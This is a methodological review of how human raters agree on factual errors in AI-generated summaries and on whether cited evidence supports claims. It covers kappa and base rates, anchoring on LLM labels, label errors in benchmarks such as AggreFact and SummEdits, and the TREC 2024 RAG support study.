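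Raw agreement between two raters sets a minimum for their average error rate. If a summary has a single correct label and the raters disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. Two raters who disagree on 12% of summaries therefore have an average error rate of at least 6%. Agreement doesn't set a maximum, because both raters can be wrong about the summaries on which they agree. To estimate how often that happens, researchers need planted errors or a reference label from a better source.

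Agreement also means little once raters have influenced one another. If they discuss each case until everyone agrees, agreement is 100% by design. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but the 100% is not evidence that it did. Showing raters the same suggestion can also raise agreement, even if they never talk. Lee and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each summary sentence, with the relevant parts of the source highlighted. Agreement was 0.28. It rose to 0.55 when the workers also saw an LLM's label, and to 0.63 when they saw its reasoning too.

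The LLM's help may have made the workers read more accurately, but copying its labels could produce much of the same rise in agreement. If two workers agree with each other and with the LLM at 0.28, and all three flag sentences at the same rate, then having each worker copy the LLM's label on a random 60% of sentences raises their agreement to 0.54, even if neither reads more accurately. The real workers did not copy everything, since they rejected 19% of the errors the LLM flagged. It is still misleading to compare their agreement with that of unaided raters, as Lee and colleagues do when they compare their 0.65 on meeting summaries with the 0.40 that linguists reached in an earlier study.

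### When raters mark different places

Kappa requires a fixed list of items, each with a label from every rater. Raters who mark spans choose their own items, so researchers usually report F1 instead. They treat one rater's marks as the reference. Precision is the share of the other rater's marks that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference marks that the other rater matched. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On a fixed list, F1 equals the "flags shared" figure in the base-rate table, because it excludes everything that both raters left unmarked.

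In the hotel study by Schmidtová and colleagues, two sets of crowd workers marked similar numbers of errors but mostly in different places, and the F1 for overlap was never above 0.34. On blurbs with long source texts, one set marked 176 spans and the other 154. On blurbs with short sources, they marked 144 and 161.

The low overlap was partly due to the workers. Only 24% passed the attention checks, one of which was a blurb that promised views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. The overlap is therefore a poor estimate of how much careful raters would agree. But it does show that raters can produce a stable error count while disagreeing widely about where the errors are, and no coefficient computed from the counts would reveal that disagreement.

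### What to publish

For two raters and a yes-or-no label, readers can compute every coefficient in this section, including those the researchers left out, from four counts: how many summaries both raters flagged, how many only A flagged, how many only B flagged, and how many both accepted. With more labels, such as "outside knowledge" or "two readings", the full table of label pairs also shows which labels raters confuse. With more than two raters, it is best to release each rater's label for each item.

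Agreement for each class should come next, because it is easy to understand and hard to inflate. In the example at the start, the raters gave 36 flags between them, and 20 of those were on summaries that both flagged, so agreement on flags is 56%. Agreement on acceptances is 148 out of 164, or 90%. The raw agreement of 84% mostly reflects the acceptances.

Any coefficient needs a confidence interval. For the kappa of 0.46 in the example, the interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.68, which covers three of Landis and Koch's grades. The usual formulas assume that items are independent, but claims from the same text often aren't. In the EJAI study, GPT-6-Astra flagged 18 claims that GPT-4o had accepted. Both humans had also accepted 15 of these, and 11 of those 15 involved the same issue, repeated across answers. A single difference of interpretation therefore counted as 11 disagreements. Researchers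 can allow for this by resampling whole documents or questions, rather than single claims, when they compute the interval.

Finally, a paper should state when the raters gave the labels behind each figure: before or after they discussed them, and with or without sight of another person's or a model's answer. *Move Fast and Mend Things*, for example, gives agreement between two annotators before they settled their differences, and uses the settled labels only as the reference for testing models. For the two raters in the example, the whole report fits in a few lines:

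Two raters, A and B, judged 100 summaries separately, before any discussion and without AI help. Both flagged 10 summaries for factual errors, only A flagged 6, only B flagged 10, and both accepted 74. Agreement was 56% on flags and 90% on acceptances. Cohen's kappa, chosen in advance, was 0.46 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.68), and Gwet's AC1 was 0.77.

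## How error rates and agreement differ between source datasets

The error rate can change with the source dataset, which is the collection of documents that the models summarize, even when the raters and instructions stay the same. When Pagnoni and colleagues built the FRANK dataset in 2021, their raters found errors in 43% of summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 92% of summaries of XSum articles.

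### One pool of raters, two news collections

FRANK covers 250 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Five models summarized the CNN/DailyMail articles and four summarized the XSum articles, producing 2,250 summaries with 4,942 sentences. Three MTurk workers judged each sentence. To qualify, they had to score more than 85% on a test of the instructions, and the researchers kept testing them with artificial errors during the work.

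FRANK's workers had a kappa of 0.58, and on average 91% of them agreed with the majority, which means that all three agreed on about 73% of sentences and split two to one on the rest. Their majority verdict agreed much more closely with one expert's judgment, with a kappa of 0.86 on 201 sentences. We would expect such a gap if most mistakes were individual lapses. If three raters each misjudged 10% of sentences independently, any two of them would agree 82% of the time, as FRANK's workers did, but the majority would be wrong on only 3%. The kappa of 0.86 implies that the majority and the expert differed on roughly 6%, so the workers probably shared some mistakes, or the expert made a few.

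The rates of 43% and 92% do not isolate the effect of the articles, because only one type of model, the pointer-generator network, appears in both halves of FRANK. This network, which can copy words directly from the article, made errors in 26% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries, where it often copied whole sentences, and in over 96% of its XSum summaries. The other CNN/DailyMail models made errors in 23% to 74% of their summaries, while even the best XSum model made errors in 83%. All of these models predate today's language models, so the rates do not describe current ones.

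### Agreement in nine datasets

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, pooled nine datasets of human labels into a benchmark called AggreFact. All nine use articles from CNN/DailyMail or XSum. Six of the nine report an agreement figure: FRANK, SummEval, XSumFaith (the labels collected by Maynez and colleagues), QAGS (the labels from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*), CLIFF, and Cao, Dong and Cheung's set of labels for names and other entities.

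| Dataset | Raters | Unit | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao, Dong and Cheung | 2 authors, 3 graduate students | Entity | Four categories | 0.81 |
| XSumFaith | 3 trained annotators | Span | Two types of hallucination | 0.80 |
| SummEval | 5 crowd workers, 3 authors | Summary | 1 to 5 | 0.70 |
| FRANK | 3 crowd workers | Sentence | Yes or no, then type of error | 0.58 |
| QAGS | 3 crowd workers | Sentence | Yes or no | 0.34 on XSum, 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail |
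| CLIFF | 2 experts | Word | Four categories | 0.35 on XSum, 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail |

AggreFact lists 0.53 for FRANK, but the table uses the 0.58 that Pagnoni and colleagues report for the yes-or-no verdict.

Trained annotators do not always rank above crowd workers in the table. The two experts behind CLIFF are an exception, but they had to choose among four labels for each word, which leaves more room to differ than a yes-or-no verdict on a sentence. Kappa also depends on the share of summaries with errors, which differs between datasets. For the hypothetical raters with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, kappa would be 0.47 on a set where 43% of summaries are flawed and 0.14 on one where 92% are.

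Comparisons within a row are fairer because QAGS and CLIFF each used the same kind of rater, unit of annotation and labels for both news collections. Agreement was lower on XSum in both studies. Heavily reworded summaries are probably harder to judge, though a different base rate of errors could explain part of the gap.

### The same summary with opposite labels

While removing duplicates, Tang, Goyal and colleagues found 100 summaries that were labelled faithful in one dataset and unfaithful in another. The conflicting labels were in FRANK and XSumFaith for 98 of them, and in FRANK and SummEval for the other two. The researchers settled all 100 by their own judgement.

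They don't report how many summaries FRANK and XSumFaith have in common, but FRANK contains only 1,000 XSum summaries, so the 98 conflicts are at least 9.8% of the shared ones. That is weak agreement, because when nearly every summary has an error, even random labels would rarely conflict. If the two datasets share all 1,000 summaries and each flags 92% of them, random labels at that rate would conflict on 15%, and the kappa between the datasets would be about 0.33. The reported agreement among each dataset's own raters is much higher, but those raters share instructions and training, so their agreement is a poor guide to whether another team would reach the same verdicts.

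The datasets also differ in the types of error found in them. In summaries by the model BART, Goyal and Durrett mostly found distortions of what the article said, while the CLIFF experts found more additions.

### Rewording and length

XSum summaries have one sentence and CNN/DailyMail summaries have about three, so comparing FRANK's two error rates per summary understates the effect of rewording. If errors occur independently across sentences, a 43% error rate for three-sentence summaries means that about 17% of sentences contain an error, compared with 92% on XSum.

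A model that rewords has more chances to change the meaning. Models trained on XSum also learn to add facts, because the journalists' introductions they are trained on add facts. In AggreFact, additions make up about 70% of the errors on XSum and about half of those on CNN/DailyMail. A current model that summarizes an XSum article from a prompt has not had that training, so its error rate is probably lower than the old XSum rates.

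Longer summaries also fail the all-parts rule more often. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing an error, 6% of three-sentence summaries will have at least one, compared with 33% of twenty-sentence summaries. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) compares datasets of long documents. The last column of the table applies the same 2% to each dataset's average summary length, to show how much length could matter.

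| Source (dataset) | Words in source | Sentences in summary | Summaries with an error, at 2% per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (LONGEVAL) | 7,457 | 19 | 32% |
| Government reports (DiverSumm) | 2,008 | 15 | 26% |
| Medical papers (LONGEVAL) | 3,888 | 8 | 15% |
| Scientific papers (DiverSumm) | 4,407 | 6 | 11% |
| Government reports (UniSumEval) | 6,296 | 6 | 11% |
| Council meetings (UniSumEval) | 978 | 4 | 8% |

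Two of the datasets contain government reports, but the expected error rate is more than twice as high in one as in the other because its summaries are longer. Two studies of "government reports" could therefore find very different error rates even if their models were equally accurate.

Most of these datasets avoid the problem by reporting the percentage of faithful sentences or clauses. Zhong and Litman favour such scores for testing automatic checkers, because a yes-or-no label is the same for a summary with one unfaithful sentence as for a summary with ten. Someone who needs a summary with no errors still has to know how many summaries contain at least one.

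When the source is long, raters may also miss the passage that supports a true sentence and mark the sentence as an error, or miss the passage that contradicts a false sentence and accept it. The measured error rate could therefore rise or fall as documents get longer.

### Older models, chosen texts and cut-offs

About 73% of AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail summaries come from models that its creators class as old, roughly those that predate the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. These models made obvious errors, such as repeating themselves. Automatic checkers were about ten percentage points less accurate on the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries than on the oldest. People probably find the newer errors harder to spot too, as the freelancers who checked story summaries for Subbiah and colleagues did. An old dataset can therefore overstate both how often current models make errors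 and how reliably raters would notice them.

Some datasets have a high share of errors by design. FaithBench, for instance, collects summaries on which automatic detectors disagree. Ding and colleagues took their documents from FaithBench, so their error rates may be higher than they would be for ordinary text. Other researchers balance their datasets so that about half of the items are wrong, which makes it easier to test a checker but means that the share of errors no longer reflects how often models err.

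Subject matter changes which inferences raters accept. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a language model summarized 31 calls about heart attack patients and sometimes inferred from the vital signs that a patient's circulation was stable. The raters marked this as a hallucination, though not as inaccurate, because nobody on the call had said it. Most readers of a news summary would accept an equally safe inference, but a doctor may want to know which conclusions a colleague drew and which the software added.

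Finally, researchers have to convert ratings into a yes-or-no judgment of accuracy, and the rule they choose affects the error rate. Suppose each of SummEval's three experts independently gives 5% of accurate summaries a 4 instead of a 5. If all three must give a 5 for a summary to pass, 14% of accurate summaries would be counted as errors, compared with less than 1% under a majority rule. The DiverSumm benchmark mixes several rules. Its summaries of government reports fail if any sentence is wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, its meeting summaries fail if they score below 5, and its chemistry summaries pass if most annotators gave the top score.

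No cut-off for counting a text as containing an error is obviously right. In *SUMMEDITS*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge dialogue summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5. It accepted 88% of those with an average rating of 5, 54% of those around 4 and 25% of those around 3. The acceptance rate had no sharp drop that would show where errors begin. In another part of their hotel study, Schmidtová and colleagues avoided a cut-off. They collected about 20 usable judgements for each of 120 texts and used the percentage of people who saw a hallucination as the result.

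### Rechecking the labels

Laban and colleagues also looked for wrong labels in the part of AggreFact with the newest summaries. GPT-4 had reported errors in 101 summaries that the benchmark labelled as faithful. An annotator read GPT-4's explanations and confirmed at least one real error in 80 of these summaries. The researchers conclude that at least 6% of the labels are wrong. The true figure may well be higher, because this check could not catch faithful summaries that the original raters had marked as unfaithful, or errors that both the raters and GPT-4 had missed.

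In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong labels and ambiguous items among 1,749 items from 14 datasets. Four language models checked every item, and LLM judges vetted the models' reasoning wherever it conflicted with the label. That left 344 items for people to read, at about four minutes each. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all items) and 159 ambiguous items (9.1%). In one ambiguous case, a rater needed to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. The two annotators assigned to each item agreed only 52% of the time at first, so the line between wrong and ambiguous is uncertain.

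Among items from AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail part, the corrections cut the number labelled unsupported from 47 to 21 and raised the number labelled supported from 47 to 62. Among items from its XSum part, the unsupported count fell only from 50 to 49. The CNN/DailyMail labels apparently contained many false alarms. One likely cause is SummEval, which supplies a quarter of that part and counts a summary as failed if it receives a single rating of 4. These counts do not describe AggreFact as a whole, because Seo and colleagues had removed statements that were unverifiable or copied from the source. The corrections also changed the ranking of checkers, with MiniCheck, a small specialized one, dropping from second place to fifth.

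Missed errors were the main problem in DeFacto, the dataset from *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had a language model suggest as many errors as possible and then reviewed each suggestion themselves. They found errors in 128 of 500 DeFacto summaries labelled as consistent. Judging by their figures, they dropped another 88 because they couldn't decide, which would leave 284 of the 500 labels standing. Across all the summaries, the number of known errors rose by 31%.

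They applied a strict standard, however. If an article calls a footballer only "Platt" and the summary calls him "Ben Platt", they count the first name as an error. Some of the 128 summaries might pass under instructions that allow true details missing from the article.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed labels in SummEval and the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS. Two of the researchers settled cases in which GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with the label. The error rate rose from 18.4% to 20.5% on SummEval and from 51.9% to 56.2% on QAGS.

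These small changes are the net result of many corrections. Of the 100 SummEval conflicts they reviewed, they overturned the label in 78, changing 56 from accurate to wrong and 22 from wrong to accurate, so the corrections partly cancelled out. They left another 142 conflicts unreviewed. If they had changed those labels in the same proportions, the error rate would have been about 23.5%. An error rate can therefore be roughly right even if many of the labels behind it are wrong. Wrong labels affect an automatic checker's score more, because that score depends on each label.

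The review also shows that cut-offs cannot explain every difference between datasets. QAGS uses the more lenient rule, a majority vote on each sentence, but its error rate is nearly three times SummEval's. The models that wrote the summaries are a better explanation, since all of the QAGS summaries come from AggreFact's oldest group of models and a quarter of SummEval's come from the newest group.

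Medical datasets have label problems too. *PlainQAFact (2025)* describes an automatic checker for plain-language summaries of biomedical research. The checker's results differed from the dataset's labels on 109 of 324 sentences, and its developers attributed 52 of those differences to wrong labels. Every simplification based on the source had been labeled factual, without a check on whether it was right. The developers have an interest in blaming the labels, so an independent review would be more convincing.

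All of these reviews started from cases where a program disagreed with a label, so they missed any error that both the raters and the programs had missed. In several of them, the reviewers read a model's argument before deciding, and a persuasive argument can lead reviewers to count a doubtful case as an error. Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers had no written definition of a hallucination to limit this effect, and each applied their own.

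### High agreement on edited summaries

After finding so many wrong labels, Laban and colleagues designed a dataset to be easier to label. An annotator first checks a short summary against its source and discards it if anything is wrong. A language model then makes about 30 small edits to it, such as replacing "limited" with "abundant". The same annotator, who now knows the source well, decides whether each edit makes the summary unfaithful. The annotator labels doubtful cases "borderline", and the researchers leave them out.

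SummEdits has 6,348 edited summaries from ten kinds of text, including news, bills, podcasts and Shakespeare's plays. Agreement was very high, with kappas from 0.87 for sales emails to 0.96 for Shakespeare and earnings calls. Adding a new kind of text cost about $300, compared with an estimated $6,000 for FRANK-style labelling.

Part of the agreement comes from leaving out borderline cases. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners (2023)*, the preprint of the study, reports an average kappa of 0.82 with them and 0.92 without them. The task is also much easier than ordinary checking, because the annotators have already found the summary accurate and only have to judge what changed, while a rater of an ordinary summary has to find the error first. The kappa of 0.92 therefore measures how well people agree about the effect of a known change, not whether they would notice the same error in a summary they had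 never seen.

The annotators for *Halluverse-M^3 (2026)* saw the original text beside an edited version, which helped them reach substantial to near-perfect agreement in every language. Datasets of edited text are useful for testing automatic checkers because their labels are likely to be right. The researchers decided how many edits to include, so the share of summaries with errors, 63% in SummEdits, doesn't show how often a model makes errors by itself.

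### Error rates for recent models

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers compare human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The workers did not know who wrote each summary. They rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for faithfulness and informativeness, but rated GPT and Claude higher for coherence. These average ratings cannot be converted into an error rate.

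Studies that do count errors use different units, and some of their models are old.

| Material | Unit | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Short passages, GPT-5 | Sentence | 6%, or 21% with outside knowledge and ambiguity |
| Clinical notes | Sentence | 1.5% |
| Rehabilitation reports | Phrase | 9%, or 29% with deductions |
| Simulated primary care records | Summary | At most 16% |
| Transcripts and emails, ChatGPT in 2023 | Summary | 18% |
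| Short stories, models from 2024 or earlier | Summary | 62.5% |

The rates for short passages come from Ding and colleagues, whose 412 summaries have about five sentences each. If 6% of sentences are wrong and errors occur independently, about 27% of five-sentence summaries contain at least one error. The passages come from several fact-checking and summarization datasets. For news articles alone, FRANK and SummEval report error rates measured by human judges, but only for models from 2020 or earlier.

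*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% and omissions in 3.45%. They judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. At 1.47% per sentence, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain a hallucination.

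Error rates for medical summaries are hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an error and how the model was prompted. In the rehabilitation study, *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, reviewers classed 9.0% of 1,190 phrases as hallucinations and 19.7% as deductions. Counting deductions as errors would roughly triple the error rate. Hallucinations fell to 1.4% of phrases when the prompt had the model write the report section by section.

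In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records*, the error rate depends on whether one counts all inaccuracies or only hallucinations. Clinicians reported 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries of 70 simulated patients, so at most 11 of the 70 summaries were affected. They called only one of these inaccuracies a hallucination. That summary attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control, when the patient had in fact tolerated the lower dose. Counting only hallucinations would give a rate of about 1%.

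Even clinicians often disagree about which medical sentences are wrong. In *CARE (2026)*, each annotator marked between 2 and 32 hallucinated sentences per dataset, and the F1 overlap between two clinicians' annotations ranged from 0.44 to 0.80. With so few errors, one or two disputed sentences can change a rate noticeably. *Faithful by Design (2026)* reports no agreement figure because a single annotator scored all 51 clinical trial summaries, which were generated by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unsupported claims were the most common problem, with an average score of 1.55 out of 3, but the models usually reported statistics correctly.

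The table's 18% for dialogue is a by-product of building SummEdits, which used ChatGPT to summarize podcasts, plays, earnings calls, sales calls and sales emails. Of these summaries, 17.8% failed the first check. That was in 2023, so the rate is out of date. *DIAL-SUMMER (2026)* has full-time annotators look for errors in newer dialogue summaries, but its error categories include any information left out from the conversation, so a rate based on all of them could not be compared with ChatGPT's.

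The story summaries that Subbiah and colleagues checked are the closest in the table to book-length fiction, but they cover short stories, and the models that wrote them are at least two years old. *LongNovel (2026)* covers novels, with kappas between two annotators of 0.82 for errors of time and 1.00 for wrong numbers. However, it is designed to test automatic detectors on pairs of summaries, not to measure how often models err. To measure a natural error rate for novels, raters would have to check unedited, unselected summaries, and someone would have to read each book closely enough to notice the errors.

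## Judging whether cited evidence is sufficient

Checking a citation is hard, even though the rater usually has to read only a paragraph rather than a report or a novel. In a 2024 study, people and a language model each gave 6,742 citations one of three labels, and their labels matched only 56% of the time.

### Five passages for one claim

A passage is relevant to a claim if it is about the same subject. It fully supports the claim if it establishes every part, and partially supports it if it establishes only some parts. For example, a passage that establishes that the Aldry repairs went over budget, but not why, partially supports the claim "The Aldry repairs went over budget because the price of steel had risen". A passage contradicts a claim if the two cannot both be true. Evidence is insufficient if it neither establishes the whole claim nor rules it out.

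| Cited passage | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found cracks in two of the Aldry bridge's steel girders. | Relevant, no support | It mentions the bridge and steel, but not the budget or prices. |
| The Aldry repairs cost a fifth more than the council had budgeted. | Partial support | It establishes the overspend but not the cause. |
| The Aldry repairs ran over budget. The price of steel had risen that winter. | Partial support | It establishes both facts but not the link between them. |
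| Auditors traced the overspend on the Aldry repairs to a rise in the price of steel. | Full support | It establishes the overspend, the price rise and the link. |
| Steel prices fell before and during the Aldry repairs. Overtime pay caused the overspend. | Contradiction | The claim cannot be true if the passage is. |

The passages about the cracks, the overspend alone, and the overspend beside the price rise are all insufficient evidence. Raters are most likely to accept the last by mistake, because it contains both halves of the claim and readers easily assume that one caused the other. The passage about overtime contradicts the claim but also confirms that the repairs went over budget, so raters need instructions to give contradiction precedence over partial support.

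Studies combine these labels in different ways. In *InsightRAG* (2026), an LLM judge marks a claim as partially supported if it overstates its source, and the published "Supported" rate includes both partially and fully supported claims. Two of the insufficient passages in the table would count as support under that rule. *CHEF* (2022), a Chinese fact-checking dataset, puts verdicts such as "partially true" under "not enough information", the same label it uses for claims that the evidence cannot settle at all.

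Raters often disagree about whether evidence supports a claim fully or only partially. In *SimInter* (2026), three people rated 105 claims, and in 32% of pairwise comparisons, one rater chose "supported" and the other "partially supported". The study's 94% support rate counts both labels, so it hides this disagreement and doesn't measure whether the evidence is sufficient. Raters may agree more when the evidence is shorter. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which pairs clinical claims with verbatim quotes, two annotators gave the same label to 64 of 70 pairs (kappa 0.85) and split between full and partial support on only three.

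### What a rater may assume

Rashkin and colleagues devised a test in which a claim passes if a hearer would agree that it holds "according to" the source. They told raters to apply it strictly, without assuming anything beyond what the text conveys. A claim fails if it changes even a slight detail or leaves out important context.

However, nobody can read a passage without some background knowledge. In one of their examples, the source says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album came out in November 1968. They accept the claim that he was 25 when it came out, although the rater has to do the subtraction. In a harder example, the source lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King*, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a rater also has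 to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and some people don't.

A workable rule is to let raters use their knowledge of the language and simple arithmetic, but no outside facts about the particular people, places or events. The trilogy claim would then need a second citation. Because this may seem pedantic, a study for general readers could also allow facts that nearly everyone knows. Raters should then write down each fact they assumed, so that an adjudicator can see why two of them disagreed.

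Instructions also differ in how certain a rater has to be. Rashkin and colleagues required every part of the claim to follow directly from the source. *FEVER* (2018), a large dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, asked annotators whether the selected sentences gave them "strong reason to believe" the claim. Given the overspend and the rise in steel prices, a rater might well feel they have strong reason to believe that the price rise caused the overspend.

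Raters in the study by Rashkin and colleagues first read each claim without its source, and saw the source only if they could understand the claim. Showing the source earlier made them too forgiving, because a source can fill in what a badly worded claim leaves out, such as what "they" refers to. In a conversation, raters could use the earlier turns to work out such references.

### The TREC 2024 support study

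TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, runs shared tests in which research groups submit the output of their search systems. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 submissions that answered questions with cited passages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained and paid the human judges. Each judge read an answer sentence and the first passage it cited, then chose full support, partial support or no support; there was no label for contradiction.

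The judges labeled 22 topics from scratch. For another 14, they saw labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and could keep or correct them.

| | From scratch: people | From scratch: GPT-4o | Correcting: people | Correcting: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 31.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% | 30.7% | 19.0% |
| Citations judged | 6,742 | 6,742 | 4,165 | 4,165 |

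People and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of citations when the people worked from scratch and 72% when they corrected the model's label. Kappa, calculated from the totals in the table, is about 0.33 and 0.57 respectively. GPT-4o was more lenient than the people. In 15% of the from-scratch cases, it chose "partial support" where the person chose "no support".

Disagreement about individual citations had little effect on how systems were ranked. Thakur and colleagues gave systems 1 point for each fully supported sentence and 0.5 for each partially supported one, and the human and GPT-4o rankings were similar, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. But this score doesn't measure how many claims have sufficient evidence. A system with partial support for every sentence would score the same as one with full support for half its sentences and none for the rest.

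### Why seeing a label can raise agreement

The rise from 56% to 72% doesn't show that the judges became more accurate. The two conditions used different topics, which could explain some of the rise. Some could also come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Anchoring may also be why the crowd workers hired by Lee and colleagues agreed more once they saw an LLM's labels. If the judges copied GPT-4o's label in a random 37% of cases, that alone would account for the whole rise.

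The labels may also have helped the judges read more accurately. Judges who saw them still overruled GPT-4o in the most extreme cases. GPT-4o chose full support and the judge chose none for 5.9% of citations when judges worked from scratch, and for 6.3% when they could see its labels. The extra agreement therefore came from smaller differences, such as full versus partial support. Anchoring would produce this pattern, since a suggestion has the most influence when the judge is unsure.

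Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly showing judges a correct label, a wrong label or no label for the same citations, using a careful panel's labels as the reference. If judges are less accurate with wrong labels than with no label, they are following the model at least some of the time.

Thakur and colleagues instead took a random sample of 537 citations on which GPT-4o and the NIST judge had disagreed, and asked an independent person to judge them from scratch.

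| Citations originally judged | Further judge agreed with GPT-4o | Further judge agreed with NIST judge |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% (kappa 0.29) | 31% (kappa −0.03) |
| By correcting a label | 52% (kappa 0.27) | 37% (kappa 0.07) |

The kappas are low partly because of how the cases were sampled. The first two labels differed in every sampled case, so the further judge could match at most one of them. Across all from-scratch citations, GPT-4o's lead over the NIST judges would be smaller. They disagreed on 44% of those citations, so the lead would be 0.44 × (51% − 31%), or about nine percentage points.

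That lead could reflect leniency rather than accuracy. The further judge chose full support for half of the 537 citations, while the NIST judges had chosen no support for 47% of them. GPT-4o chose partial support for about half, which put it between the two. A stricter further judge might have agreed more with the NIST judges. Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people, but one extra opinion per citation is too little evidence for that. The disagreement does show that a single person's label is a poor reference for whether a citation supports a claim.

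### Claims that go further than their evidence

Many insufficient citations point to a source that is on the right topic and even reports the right finding, but the claim is worded more strongly than the source supports. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "citation laundering" and collects examples of five kinds.

| What is too strong | Cited evidence | Claim |
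|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with up to a 40% risk of neurodevelopmental disorders in the child. | Taking it results in up to a 40% risk. |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–62. | Men were more susceptible. |
| Scope | In children with a type of prolonged seizure, one drug was not superior to another. | The same holds for patients in general. |
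| Time | As of 2019, New Jersey had nine casinos. | There are currently nine. |
| Number | One Ebola patient typically infects 1.5 to 2.0 others. | One patient infects 2.0 others. |

Each of these claims might be true. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to ignore that and judge only what the displayed passage allows.

Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidate items, each with a passage, an accurate claim and an exaggerated version of that claim. They decided whether the passage supported the accurate claim but not the exaggerated one, and reached a kappa of 0.78 before adjudication. Both saw the same suggested answers, including the decisive words in the passage and a rationale, and seeing these may have raised their agreement. They also saw the two claims side by side. A rater who sees only "Men were more susceptible" has to notice unaided that the passage reads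 "may have been", and the study doesn't measure how often people do.

The study tested four language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 198 of the pairs. When asked whether the passage supported the claim, the models failed to score the accurate claim above the exaggerated one 47% of the time, counting ties as failures. When asked whether the passage licensed the claim exactly as worded, they failed 24.5% of the time. Listing the five kinds of exaggeration in the prompt didn't reduce failures further. Nobody has shown that people respond to the new wording in the same way, but researchers could adopt it without extra work.

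### Forty claims and a judge that saw overstatement

An LLM judge can also label claims as exaggerated when people don't. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT models weaken authors' claims when revising scientific papers. To check whether the original claims were too strong, they had an LLM judge compare 482 of them with evidence sheets listing each paper's methods and results. The judge could label a claim supported, overstated, contradicted, an interpretation, or not covered by the sheet.

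Two PhD students then labelled 40 of the claims from the same sheets, without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with each other on 30 claims (kappa 0.66). One agreed with the judge on 19 and the other on 21.

| Judge's label | Claims | Both students agreed with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 12 | 9 |
| Overstated or contradicted | 12 | 0 |
| Interpretation | 8 | 4 |
| Not covered | 8 | 4 |

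The students never both upheld an "overstated" or "contradicted" label. One student alone may have upheld a few, since the table accounts for only 17 of the 19 and 21 matches. Liao and colleagues sensibly drew no conclusions from the judge's labels. The judge's overall agreement with the students, about 50%, would not have shown that its errors were concentrated in the labels that mattered most to their question.

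In a separate check, two other students read the full papers and judged 58 claims, most of which GPT-6-astra had retracted. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the paper supported the claim, with a kappa of 0.78. Among the 48 claims that both thought the model had changed, they agreed that 20 were overstated or contradicted. So people do find overstated claims in this material when they have the whole paper. The evidence sheets may have contained too little information for that judgment, although the two checks used different people and different claims.

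### "Not enough information" in fact-checking

Fact-checking datasets have a label for insufficient evidence, usually "not enough information", but its meaning varies. In *FEVER* it means that nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim. In *HoVer* (2020), whose claims can require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it means that the facts shown to the rater don't settle the claim. Only *HoVer*'s label matches a citation checker's task, which is to judge whether the evidence provided is sufficient.

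Annotators agree fairly well on both FEVER and HoVer, for which *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) reports kappas of 0.68 and 0.63. These figures cover all the labels, so they don't show how well people agree about insufficiency. HoVer also kept only the claims on which at least three of five workers agreed, which favours easy ones. When another annotator labelled 100 of HoVer's claims, only 63% of the labels matched the majority label.

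HoVer reports that the line between "refuted" and "not enough information" is especially blurred. In one example, the claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence is a statement that the English director Christopher Nolan made *The Dark Knight* in 2010. "English" conflicts with "American", but Bale could have starred in another film that year, so the evidence is insufficient.

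Some datasets contain "not enough information" labels that no person has checked. For *Check-COVID* (2023), annotators picked the smallest set of sentences in a scientific abstract that settled a claim. The researchers then paired some claims with one of the remaining sentences and labelled those pairs as insufficient. But a sentence outside the smallest set can still support the claim, for instance by repeating the finding.

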